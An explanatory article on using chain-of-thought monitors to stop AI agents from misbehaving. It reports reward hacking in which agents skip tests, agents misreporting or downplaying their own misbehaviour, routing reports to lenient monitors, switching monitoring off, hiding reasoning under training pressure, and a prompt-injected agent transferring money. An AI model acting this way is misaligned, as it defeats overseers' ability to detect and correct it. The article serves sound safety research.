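# Live chain-of-thought monitoring as a runtime control signal

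## Written reasoning and why it can reveal intent

Chain-of-thought monitoring means supervising an AI system by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. It applies to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write intermediate text, called the chain of thought (CoT), before their final output. A second system, the CoT monitor, reads this text, often together with the model's actions, and flags signs of misbehaviour. The monitor is usually another language model with instructions about what to look for.

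Ordinary language models can also write out their steps when a user asks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits, argues that this text deserves less trust because it is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the model's other output. Reasoning models learn to write out their steps through a different kind of training, reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the text that led to high scores more likely. When the grader looks only at the final answer, the score doesn't depend directly on how the reasoning reads. The model would lose its reward if a plan to cheat appeared in its answer, but there is no penalty for writing the plan in its reasoning. "Intent"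 here means only a plan in the text to do something the user or developer would object to.

### The agent loop

A single response can involve from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words), according to OpenAI's developer documentation. The text tends to read like working notes. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes Claude restating the problem, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and dropping paths that fail.

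A model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools. A tool call is a step that acts on the outside world, such as running a command or editing a file. Usually, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. *Thinking Mode*, documentation from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, shows a complete run in which a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model writes in its reasoning that it first needs tomorrow's date, then calls a date tool, which returns 19 April 2026. In its next piece of reasoning, it works out that tomorrow is 20 April, then calls a weather tool, which returns "cloudy" and temperatures of 7 to 13 °C. After one more line of reasoning, the model writes its answer.

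So each action in that run follows text that gives the reason for it, but this isn't guaranteed. Anthropic says that if a Claude model accepts a request that forces it to use a tool, the response starts with the tool call and contains no reasoning.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes the case that made written reasoning interesting for safety. OpenAI was training an agent on programming tasks, giving it a partly finished code repository and telling it to make all the unit tests pass (unit tests are small programs that check whether a piece of code does its job). In one run, the agent wrote in its reasoning that a certain setup function could make the test software skip every test, named the file where the function should go, and added, "This should skip all tests." It then edited the code to include exactly that function. This is reward hacking,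 earning a high training reward in a way the designers did not intend. Anyone reading the reasoning as it was written would have known the purpose of the edit before the file changed.

In this example the edit is only a few lines long, and a competent programmer could see what it does without the reasoning. The reasoning should become more valuable as the action gets larger. OpenAI gives the case of a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code, which would be very hard to find from the code alone but much easier to find if the agent had mentioned it in its reasoning. The company reports that its monitor was far more effective with the reasoning than with the actions alone.

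### Who can read it

A reasoning model's response involves three kinds of text. The raw reasoning is what the model generates before its answer. A summary is a shorter account of that reasoning, which the developer may pass on. The final answer is the part meant for the user. In a sample that OpenAI published, a user asks for the capital of France. The answer is one sentence, and the summary is a paragraph about keeping the reply brief while perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm.

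The company that runs the model has the raw text. Many of its customers do not:

- OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning from its hosted models. Customers can opt in to a summary.
- Anthropic returns a summary at most, and a different model writes it. On newer Claude models even the summary is off by default.
- Google's documentation for its Gemini models says that only summaries leave the system, although customers pay for the full reasoning.
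- DeepSeek returns the chain of thought in its own field, next to the answer.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which surveyed providers in March 2026, also lists the Qwen and Mistral models as returning raw reasoning. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another source of raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells people who host the company's open-weight models how to pass on the raw text, which OpenAI withholds in its own hosted service.

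A summary can be a poor substitute for the full reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on 22 European Court of Human Rights cases under three prompt settings. The models averaged between 1,700 and 3,500 reasoning tokens per case, yet the summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, depending on the setting. A customer's monitor would have had nothing to read in those cases. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but it is less clear whether one incriminating sentence among several thousand would count as a key idea. A monitor that reads summaries cannot recover what the summarizer dropped.

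OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says only that the raw reasoning is withheld "for safety", and Anthropic's stated reason is to prevent misuse. Monitoring may offer another reason to withhold it. Korbak and colleagues point out that users who could see the raw reasoning could report problems in it, but developers would then face legal and reputational pressure to train it to look safe, and that training might make it less reliable as evidence. They make no recommendation either way. The industry body Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) declines to recommend public disclosure for much the same reason. The argument seems sound, if limited, but it also suits companies that have commercial reasons to keep the text private. Because the text is withheld, a firm building an agent on one of these hosted models cannot run the kind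 of monitor that the model's developer can.

### Why the plan should appear in the text at all

Korbak and colleagues offer two reasons, which they call necessity and propensity.

The necessity argument starts from the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all frontier models, which produces text one token at a time. For each token, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use what the layers below it computed for this token and earlier ones. Because nothing flows back down the stack, a result from a high layer can become the starting point of further computation only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom as new input. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps a model can take one after another without writing anything. A longer calculation has to pass through the text, so the chain of thought serves as the model's working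 memory.

Transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks because of their architecture, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. A model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. The paper argues on empirical grounds that humans can understand the chain of thought by default, because models learn from human writing first and tend to keep using words the way people do. It calls the combination of these two claims the externalized reasoning property.

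For this to help with safety, the worst harms must also require difficult tasks. The paper considers this likely for many of them, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights out of the company's control, because these require planning ahead and avoiding detection. It leaves open whether this is true of dangerous actions in general. Some need little thought, and there will be more of these as people routinely give AI systems high-stakes work.

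As its authors acknowledge, the argument shows only that some of the reasoning must appear in the text, and this need not include the incriminating part. A model could write out the technical steps while their purpose stays in its internal computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that hard tasks force models "to reveal their reasoning and making them monitorable", which is a stronger claim than the argument from architecture alone can support.

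The simpler claim, propensity, is that a model often writes down its plan even when it could act without doing so. Korbak and colleagues collect examples from other researchers, including "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage" and, from an agent that had fallen for instructions planted in a web page, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) restated this second reason as a claim about what models are able to do rather than what they usually do, saying that they struggle to suppress information even when instructed to.

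If monitoring works because models need written reasoning to do hard tasks, it should hold up on those tasks even when a model has something to gain by hiding, and a model that loses its chain of thought should fail at them. The monitor should do worst on simple harmful acts. If monitoring works because models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, the monitor should catch simple acts too, but it could stop working if training, or a model's awareness that someone is reading, changes that tendency. An agent that writes "Let's hack" fits both explanations, and "Chain of Thought Monitorability" says it is unclear how much of the success so far comes from each. The paper also warns that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, the absence of anything suspicious in the chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety.

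They call the opportunity fragile because both reasons depend on how developers build and train models today, and they describe four ways to lose it:

1. More reinforcement learning on outcomes could let the text drift away from legible language, since nothing in the reward asks for legibility. Earlier experiments with models trained in this way found some drift from readable English.
2. Developers could train the reasoning directly, for example to be shorter or to avoid offensive content, and it might then reflect the model's decisions less well.
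3. Pressure could arrive indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please may change the reasoning as well.
4. New architectures could do long reasoning in internal numerical states, with no need to write it out.

The first undermines the assumption that people can read the text, the second and third could weaken propensity, and the fourth would remove necessity. The authors allow that a developer could reasonably accept slightly less readable reasoning for a large gain in alignment, since training the reasoning directly might make models behave better.

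### Terms for judging a monitor

Recall is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Evaluating a monitor requires both, because misbehaviour is usually rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are bad. A monitor with 80% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate catches 8 of the 10 but also flags about 20 of the 990 harmless ones, so most of its flags are wrong.

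Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify a given property of a model's behaviour from the text it is allowed to read. It depends on both the property and the text. The same model might be easy to monitor for tampering with tests but hard to monitor for flattery, or easy to monitor from its raw reasoning but hard to monitor from summaries.

Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer or action. People often treat faithfulness and monitorability as interchangeable, but *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for one does not by itself establish the other. The test-skipping agent's reasoning might have left out half of what led it to cheat, and a monitor would still have caught it because the reasoning included the plan. Reasoning could also be perfectly faithful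 but written in a shorthand that no monitor can decode. The paper calls for every claim about oversight to state which property it concerns and what access to the reasoning the researchers had.

Researchers also measure the two in different ways. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), the faithfulness test gives a second model one question together with the first model's reasoning and answer, and asks it to predict the first model's answer to a slightly altered question. The score depends on how much the reasoning improves the prediction. For monitorability, the researchers introduce something that changes the model's answer, and a monitor that sees only the reasoning has to detect the influence. The score there is the g-mean²:

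g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall and scores zero.

### When a monitor is a control signal

None of these measures shows whether the monitor prevents anything. In OpenAI's experiment, the monitor flagged reward hacks during training, and after staff noticed two that affected nearly all the training environments, they patched the bugs by hand. The patches protected later training but could not undo the edits the agent had already made, which the monitor had recorded but not prevented.

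Monitoring becomes a control signal when the monitor's verdict can change what happens next. The natural point to intervene is after the model writes a tool call and before the surrounding software runs it. Korbak and colleagues write that when the monitor flags something at that point, the system can block the response, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review. If the monitor flagged the test-skipping agent's plan, the software would hold the edit and the tests would stay in place.

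How accurate the monitor must be depends on what happens when it flags a step. According to the paper, even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the model can easily retry the step. If every flag stops the agent until a person reviews it, the same false-alarm rate could make the agent useless.

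## How a monitor turns reasoning into a decision

A monitor has to turn pages of reasoning into a single decision about an action, such as allow or stop. Its developers choose what the monitor model reads and how much at a time, what instructions it follows, what form its verdict takes, when a verdict counts as a flag, and what the surrounding software does with a flag. Each choice affects how much misbehaviour gets through and how much harmless work the monitor interrupts.

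### From reasoning to verdict

A monitor needs to read the task as well as the reasoning, because an action that is harmless in one task can be harmful in another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. The command alone does not show that it goes too far. A monitor's input should therefore include the user's request, the reasoning so far and the exact tool call proposed.

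Anthropic's own check is an action-only monitor. Its classifier, the model that makes the decision, reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning and other text so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had already approved the action. It also removed tool results, because attackers can plant instructions in them. When Anthropic restored both, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users wanted. A CoT monitor can see the agent's plan because it reads the reasoning, but this also exposes it to persuasion.

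Reasoning arrives as a stream of tokens, so a monitor that works during the run needs a rule for dividing it into steps. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) describes a monitor that treats every blank line as the end of a step. Each time the reasoning model completes a step, the monitor model receives the original problem, all the earlier steps and the new one. It needs the earlier steps because it can only detect a contradiction or a drift away from the question by comparing the new step with what came before.

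Blank lines can be a poor way to divide reasoning into steps. In one of the paper's cases, a small model got stuck repeating itself without producing a blank line, so the monitor received the entire loop as a single step. The monitor detected the loop but hit its output limit while quoting it, and the run took longer than it would have without a monitor. The researchers suggest splitting the text after a fixed number of tokens instead.

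The monitor in this system is a language model with no extra training, so its judgments depend heavily on its prompt. The prompt limits it to judging the newest step and lists nine kinds of error. These are misreadings of the problem, such as dropping a condition; mistakes in the working, such as calculation errors and contradictions; and failures of direction, such as loops and conclusions without reasoning.

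Google's Gemini-3-Flash, used as the monitor, found the right step in 63% of faulty traces without the list and 87% with it. When the fault was a loop, the figure rose from 2% to 94%. A monitor told only to look for errors can miss a whole category of them, so whoever writes the prompt has to anticipate what might go wrong.

For each step, the monitor model returns five fields: whether there is an error, its type, a confidence between 0 and 1, a word-for-word quotation of the faulty text, and an explanation of up to 50 words. The quotation lets a reviewer go straight to the evidence.

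When a monitor returns a score, its operators choose a threshold and flag any score above it. A lower threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. Wang and colleagues collect a confidence score but interrupt the model based on the yes-or-no field, so the wording of the prompt effectively sets the threshold.

Anthropic also uses wording for this. Its classifier first works as a fast filter, with an instruction to "err on the side of blocking", and answers with a single token. If it flags the action, the software sends the same input again with a request for careful reasoning. The company measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped:

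| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter, then careful reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The careful reading clears about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases about one in nine of the overstepping actions that the filter caught. The test had only 52 actions, so the 17% miss rate represents about nine misses, and the true rate could be quite different.

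After the monitor raises a flag, the software can refuse the action, hold it until a person or a stronger model has reviewed it, ask the user, or end the run. In Claude Code, the agent receives a refusal with the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

By default, Claude Code originally asked users before running any command or changing any file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic says that people stop paying close attention after enough of them. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high acceptance rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans use the classifier by default from 14 August 2026.

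### What the step-by-step monitor caught

Wang and colleagues tested their monitor on 450 traces in which human annotators had marked the first faulty step. They counted the monitor as correct only if it identified exactly that step. Gemini-3-Flash did so in 87.11% of traces, two open-weight models (gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) in 83.56% each, and the older GPT-4o in 68.67%. A model trained specifically to grade steps in mathematical solutions did so in 68%.

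The paper describes drawing 50 of these traces from each of six datasets, 300 in total, but its scores fit a design with 50 traces for each of the nine error types. If that was the design, the overall figure gives rare and common errors equal weight, and a monitor in use could do better or worse depending on which errors its model tends to make. The best monitor found only 42% of the cases in which the model had dropped a condition of the problem.

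The monitor raised false alarms on two of the 193 traces with no errors, a rate of 1.04%. With so few false alarms, the true rate could easily be three times as high. The traces were solutions to maths problems, which are shorter and more orderly than the reasoning of an agent working through a codebase for an hour.

The researchers also ran the monitor live, with GPT-4o as the monitor model, on 100 maths questions where attackers added text to the prompt to steer a model towards wrong answers. One attack produced a wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3.2 78% of the time without the monitor and never with it. For another attack, the rate fell from 30% to 3%. These figures count only wrong answers avoided. A run that the monitor halts gives no answer, which protects the user but leaves the problem unsolved. The paper's abstract claims robustness against attackers who adapt to the monitor, but its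 discussion says this needs further systematic study.

The monitor looks for flawed reasoning, whatever the cause, so it counts an honest arithmetic mistake as unsafe. These results don't measure how well it detects intent. A logically sound plan to sabotage a codebase might contain none of the nine errors, unless the monitor treated it as drifting from the goal. The paper excludes sound reasoning that leads to harmful content from its scope, and it leaves agents and tool use to future work. A developer could use the same method with a list of bad intentions in place of the list of errors, but the 87% might not hold.

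### When to check

The step-by-step monitor runs in parallel, so the reasoning model can keep writing while the monitor reads. This does little harm when the model is solving a maths problem, but an agent could send a tool call before the monitor has judged an earlier step. To prevent this, the software has to make the tool call wait. A blocking check must finish before the action goes ahead. An asynchronous check runs while the agent continues or after it has finished.

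| When the check runs | What it can still prevent | What it is too late for |
|---|---|---|
| During the reasoning | The rest of the plan and any action that would follow from it | Actions from earlier in the run |
| Before a tool call | That action | Actions from earlier in the run |
| At the end of a turn | Delivery of the answer, and any later step that relies on it | Sent messages, leaked data, deletions with no backup |
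| After the session | The same misbehaviour in later sessions | Everything the agent did in this session |

The check before a tool call seems the best placed of these to prevent harm, because the monitor can read the whole plan before the agent acts. It also doesn't have to cover every call. Claude Code, for example, lets the agent read files, and edit files inside the project folder, without consulting the classifier, because reading changes nothing and the user can review project edits through version control. Harm can still build up over several calls that each look innocent, so the monitor also needs to see the earlier calls.

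A check at the end of a turn is useful when agents pass work to each other. If a Claude Code agent delegates part of a job to a second agent, the classifier reviews everything the second agent did before the results go back to the first. Anthropic does this because instructions planted in a web page could have hijacked the second agent halfway through. If the classifier flags the work, the results go back with a warning and are not discarded.

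*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that reads the tool use and reasoning of OpenAI's internal coding agents after their sessions end and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. Because this happens afterward, the agent never has to wait, and the monitor has the full record, including whether the agent carried out a plan or dropped it.

But by then the harm may have happened, as Golchin and Wetter (2026) point out in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*. They say current monitoring generally works this way, which is too broad a claim. Claude Code's classifier runs before the action, though it ignores the reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a newer set-up at OpenAI, in which classifiers on a model's internal state pass suspicious cases to an automated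 investigator that can page staff.

### Why a thought is weaker evidence than an action

Checking during the reasoning gives the earliest warning, but models try out ideas as they reason and drop many of them. An agent whose tests keep failing might write that it could delete them, decide that this would defeat the purpose, and fix the code instead. A monitor that stops the run at the first suspicious sentence treats this agent the same as one that deletes the tests. Waiting for the tool call lets the monitor tell them apart.

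False alarms are more likely in long traces because each step is another chance for one. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, its errors are independent, and a single flag ends the run, then it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of ending a harmless 50-step run.

Wang and colleagues instruct the monitor model in its prompt not to count guesses (such as "Maybe X is true") or questions as errors unless they are presented as firm conclusions. A monitor for intent could use a similar rule and flag "I'll delete the tests" but not "I could delete the tests".

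Some evidence suggests that a monitor can over-flag badly without such care. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave six open models multiple-choice questions in maths, science and ethics, with a misleading cue in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". A monitor then looked for signs that the cue had swayed the model. By the paper's measures, it missed only 1% to 4% of cases, depending on the model, but in 31% to 59% of cases it raised a flag even though the model had kept its original answer. The researchers think the monitor focused too much on whether the reasoning mentioned the cue and too little on whether the model followed it.

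The exact percentages are unreliable because of how the paper calculates them. Its measure of over-sensitivity multiplies the share of all responses that the monitor flagged by the share in which the model kept its answer, without counting how often the two happened together. A perfect monitor, which flags only the answers that a cue changed, should have an over-sensitivity of zero. But if the cue changes 20% of answers and the model keeps its original answer in 70% of cases, the measure gives 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%.

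The finding probably still holds, though. The published figures imply that the monitor flagged roughly nine in ten of Qwen3-14B's responses. The models in the study switched to the suggested answer only about 20% to 27% of the time, so most of the flagged responses must have been ones that did not follow the cue.

The choice of monitor model also matters. Of the candidates Yang and colleagues compared, GPT-4o-mini flagged harmless reasoning most often and GPT-5-nano missed the most misbehaviour. The researchers used the disagreements between these two to train a small monitor that reports a category, a severity and quoted evidence for each flag. It scored best on six of the eight kinds of cue, although its training data covered the same eight kinds. But it did worse than all four other monitors on the cue that offered the model information it was not authorised to use, which is perhaps the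 closest to real misconduct.

Sometimes, however, the reasoning is the only evidence. Anthropic points out that CoT monitoring could catch a model whose actions look innocent but whose reasoning reveals its intent, while an action-only check could catch a model that hides its reasoning and then breaks a rule. A suspicious thought can therefore justify checking the next tool call more closely, for example by lowering the threshold for flagging it, even when it doesn't justify ending the run.

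### Why most flags can be wrong

The rarity of misbehaviour limits what any threshold can achieve. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It depends on recall, on the false-alarm rate and on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are harmful:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose an agent service carries out one million actions, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful actions and 999,900 harmless ones. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 90 of the harmful actions and about 10,000 of the harmless ones, so its precision is about 0.9%. A human reviewer would read about 110 harmless actions for every harmful one.

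If every flagged action then goes to a second, independent check with 95% recall and the same 1% false-alarm rate, the pair's recall is the product of the two recalls, and its false-alarm rate is the product of the two false-alarm rates. Putting these products into the formula gives the pair's precision.

| | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Precision | Total recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
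| One check | 90 | about 10,000 | about 0.9% | 90% |
| Two independent checks | 85.5 on average | about 100 | about 46% | 85.5% |

The extra check makes flags about fifty times more likely to be right but lowers recall by 4.5 percentage points. It can't raise recall because it runs only on actions the first check flagged. A single check with 90% recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless actions, to reach 50% precision.

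All of this assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that if the first wrongly flags a harmless action, the second is no more likely to flag that action than any other harmless one. In practice, different monitors will often flag the same harmless actions. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain and precision would be about 4%. Two checks that read different material, such as the reasoning and the actions alone, should share fewer errors than two that read the same text.

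Anthropic's filter and its more careful follow-up read the same input, so they should not be treated as independent. But the published figures for the pair already include any overlap, so they can be used directly in the formula. At the same assumed base rate of 1 in 10,000, a recall of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% give a precision of about 2%. Claude Code can tolerate this because, according to Anthropic, a false alarm usually means the agent has to retry only once.

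### Letting the model report itself

A developer can also let the model trigger a response itself, by giving it a tool for reporting its own misbehaviour. A call to the tool opens a review during the run. No second model has to read the whole trace to find the problem, but the method only works if the model uses the tool.

Golchin and Wetter (October 2026) tested this on four open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6), using 50 cases for each of three kinds of misbehaviour. In the sycophancy cases, a maths or science question came with a hint that might sway the answer. The reward-hacking cases presented the hint as leaked material, and the bias cases tested whether the model tailored its advice to details such as the user's age. GPT-5 read each full session and decided whether it warranted a report.

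When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of warranted cases on average. The figure rose to about 87% when the prompt required at least one call to a monitoring tool, and to about 147% when the prompt tied the model's evaluation to making a call. Because the last figure exceeds 100%, the percentages evidently compare the number of reports with the number of warranted cases, and some reports concerned sessions in which nothing was wrong. The reports became less reliable as the pressure to file them increased.

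The 16% depends on which cases GPT-5 counted as warranted, and it included low-severity ones. The researchers define low severity as misbehaviour that appeared in the model's thoughts or actions without affecting its output. Some of the missing reports may therefore have concerned ideas that had no effect on the output.

The results are worse for serious cases than the average suggests. The paper says that models never reported high-severity misbehaviour, which differs slightly from its appendix. Across all conditions, the models filed reports on 478 cases that GPT-5 rated as medium or high severity, but they labelled 474 of these as low. No model used the label "high". A system that reviewed every report would have picked up these cases, but one that reviewed only those the model rated above low would have discarded nearly all of them.

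The models could also choose who received the report. Given an AI monitor and a human one, most models strongly favoured the AI. When the researchers also offered junior, senior and lead human reviewers, the lead received almost no reports. Golchin and Wetter conclude that models seek out the most lenient monitor. The models may instead have avoided the lead because they rated their own misbehaviour as minor, but this would still send serious cases to the wrong reviewer.

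The models could also switch monitoring off. In a condition that rewarded tool use but made the first attempts fail, DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched it off in 47% of runs when it had one AI and one human monitor to choose from, while Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in at most 3%. A developer could avoid this by not providing an off switch. The reluctance to report may be harder to fix by prompting, but training could help. In earlier work the paper cites, training agents to report their own scheming through a tool call reduced undetected scheming more than comparable external monitors did.

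## How much the reasoning adds to detection

The test-skipping agent wrote down its plan before editing the code, but one example can't show how often a monitor would miss such a plan, or how much it would catch from the edits alone. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, using a reasoning model that OpenAI was training on coding tasks. They gave the same instructions to two GPT-4o monitors. The action-only monitor saw the agent's tool calls and final outputs, and the CoT monitor also saw its reasoning. The agent was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, so both monitors were weaker programmers than the agent.

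The researchers measured recall on the two widespread hacks that staff later patched. One exploited a bug to exit before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the test software skip tests. Both left a recognisable string in the code, so the researchers could find them afterwards with a text search and use the results as the correct labels.

| | Action-only monitor | CoT monitor |
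|---|---|---|
| Recall, early exit | 40% | 93% |
| Recall, skipped tests | 80% | 97% |
| Recall, both hacks | 60% | 95% |
| Precision, both hacks | 81% | 77% |

With the reasoning, the monitor missed 5% of the hacks instead of 40%. Its precision was slightly lower, but this may be due to the answer key rather than more false alarms. The monitors were looking for any kind of cheating and the key contained only two kinds, so a correct flag for another hack counted as an error. The CoT monitor did find other hacks, including runs where the agent wrote empty functions because the tests were thin and one where it decompiled a reference solution that should not have been in the task. The two hacks in the answer key were common, which raised the precision of both monitors.

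The code contained enough evidence for a text search to find these hacks, but GPT-4o often failed to recognise it. The result therefore shows how much the reasoning helped this monitor. A stronger action-only monitor might have narrowed the gap.

Of the two widespread hacks, the monitor detected the early exit at about the same time as staff did and the skipped tests a little earlier. The monitor was probably more useful for hacks that worked on only one problem, which don't recur often enough for people to come across them. Nobody knows how many hacks escaped both the monitor and the staff. The researchers say they have found few, but they describe this as anecdotal.

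In a second experiment, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the reasoning of a less advanced agent reached almost perfect recall halfway through training. The monitor stayed the same, but its recall rose because the agent began to describe its cheating more openly. Recall therefore depends on what the agent writes in its reasoning as well as on the monitor's ability. Recall fell to near zero when the researchers penalised an agent for reasoning that the monitor flagged.

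### Testing more than reward hacking

Baker and colleagues studied one kind of misbehaviour in one kind of task. In December 2025, Melody Guan and other OpenAI researchers published *Monitoring Monitorability*, which also covers sycophancy, bias, scheming and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes its 13 evaluations, which run in 24 environments and come in three types:

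- Intervention evaluations add something to the prompt or the environment, such as a hint about the answer. The monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning that the addition influenced the model.
- Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
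- Outcome-property evaluations use behaviour that researchers can check from the output, such as cheating on a coding task. The monitor has to predict that behaviour from the reasoning or the actions.

Some of the evaluations, which OpenAI calls neutral, involve no misbehaviour. OpenAI expects these to remain usable if models misbehave less often in tests, which would leave the other evaluations little to detect. It is less clear how well the neutral evaluations predict whether a monitor would catch real misconduct.

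In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and said that OpenAI would report results for its future frontier reasoning models. Other developers have started to use the datasets. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size.

### How the score works

The score for outcome-property evaluations is g-mean², which combines recall and the false-alarm rate. For process evaluations, researchers can measure only recall, because a model with the right answer must have used one of the listed solutions, but they can't tell from a wrong answer what the model tried. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of the evaluations on 12 models, therefore reports only recall for process evaluations.

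Intervention evaluations need a more complicated version. When a model gives the hinted answer, nobody can tell whether the hint caused it, because the model sometimes gives that answer without the hint. The researchers therefore run each question many times with and without the hint, and estimate what share of the hinted answers the hint must account for. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, set out the calculation:

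R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

adjusted recall = observed recall / R, up to a maximum of 1

g-mean² = adjusted recall × √(s₁ × s₀)

Here p₁ and p₀ are how often the model gives the hinted answer with and without the hint, and R is the share of hinted answers that the hint must account for. Observed recall is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags in the runs with the hint. The specificities, s₁ and s₀, are the shares of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag. The harmless cases for s₁ are the runs with the hint in which the model gave a different answer, and those for s₀ are all the runs without the hint.

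Suppose a model answers one question 30 times in each condition. It gives the hinted answer 24 times with the hint and 6 times without it, so p₁ = 0.8, p₀ = 0.2 and R = 0.75. On these figures, the hint accounts for at least 18 of the 24 hinted answers. The monitor flags 12 of the 24, which is an observed recall of 0.5 and an adjusted recall of 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67. If the monitor also wrongly flags 1 of the 6 other answers and 1 of the 30 runs without the hint, then s₁ = 0.83 and s₀ = 0.97:

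g-mean² = 0.67 × √(0.83 × 0.97) ≈ 0.60

The adjustment assumes the best case for the monitor, in which all 12 flags fell on answers that the hint caused, so the monitor caught 12 of the 18, or 67%. But 6 of those flags might have fallen on answers that the model would have given anyway, in which case the monitor caught only 6 of the 18, or 33%. Fu and colleagues prove that the true figure lies between these bounds and that the standard score uses the upper one.

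The choice of bound can reverse a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write reasoning that is easier to monitor. On one test, its score rose by 12.45 points with the upper bound but fell by 6.22 points with the lower bound. They also report that Guan and others independently derived equivalent bounds in October 2026.

Other papers use similar names for different calculations. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) multiplies recall by specificity with no adjustment. For input interventions, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the adjusted recall alone, so a monitor that flagged every run would get a perfect score. The same score may therefore mean quite different things in different papers.

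### Reasoning, actions or both

The OpenAI researchers gave the monitor only the reasoning, only the actions and final answer, or everything. They report that monitoring the reasoning was substantially more effective than monitoring the actions and answers alone in almost every setting. This finding agrees with the coding result and covers a much wider range of behaviour.

The design of some evaluations probably widens the gap between monitors that read the reasoning and monitors that see only actions. If a model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, the answer looks the same whether or not a hint caused it, so an action-only monitor has almost no evidence. An agent that edits files and runs commands leaves much more evidence in its actions. The average advantage of reading the reasoning across all the evaluations is therefore a poor estimate of the advantage for such an agent.

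OpenAI describes most frontier reasoning models as fairly but not perfectly monitorable. The clearest exception was on Scruples, a test of whether the reasoning reveals sycophancy, where monitorability was very low. This fits the necessity argument, since a model doesn't need a long calculation to agree with a user.

### What changes the result

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied eight methods to Qwen3-4B, four that shorten reasoning and four that extend it. With methods that produced longer outputs, the model also mentioned a misleading cue more often (a correlation of 0.63), and the monitor missed fewer cue-driven answers. But these methods also change things other than length. For example, some ask the model to review its own work, which alone could make it mention the cue.

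Reinforcement learning seemed to do little damage to monitorability. In two frontier training runs that OpenAI tracked, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Two runs are a small sample, and the company says much larger runs could still degrade monitorability.

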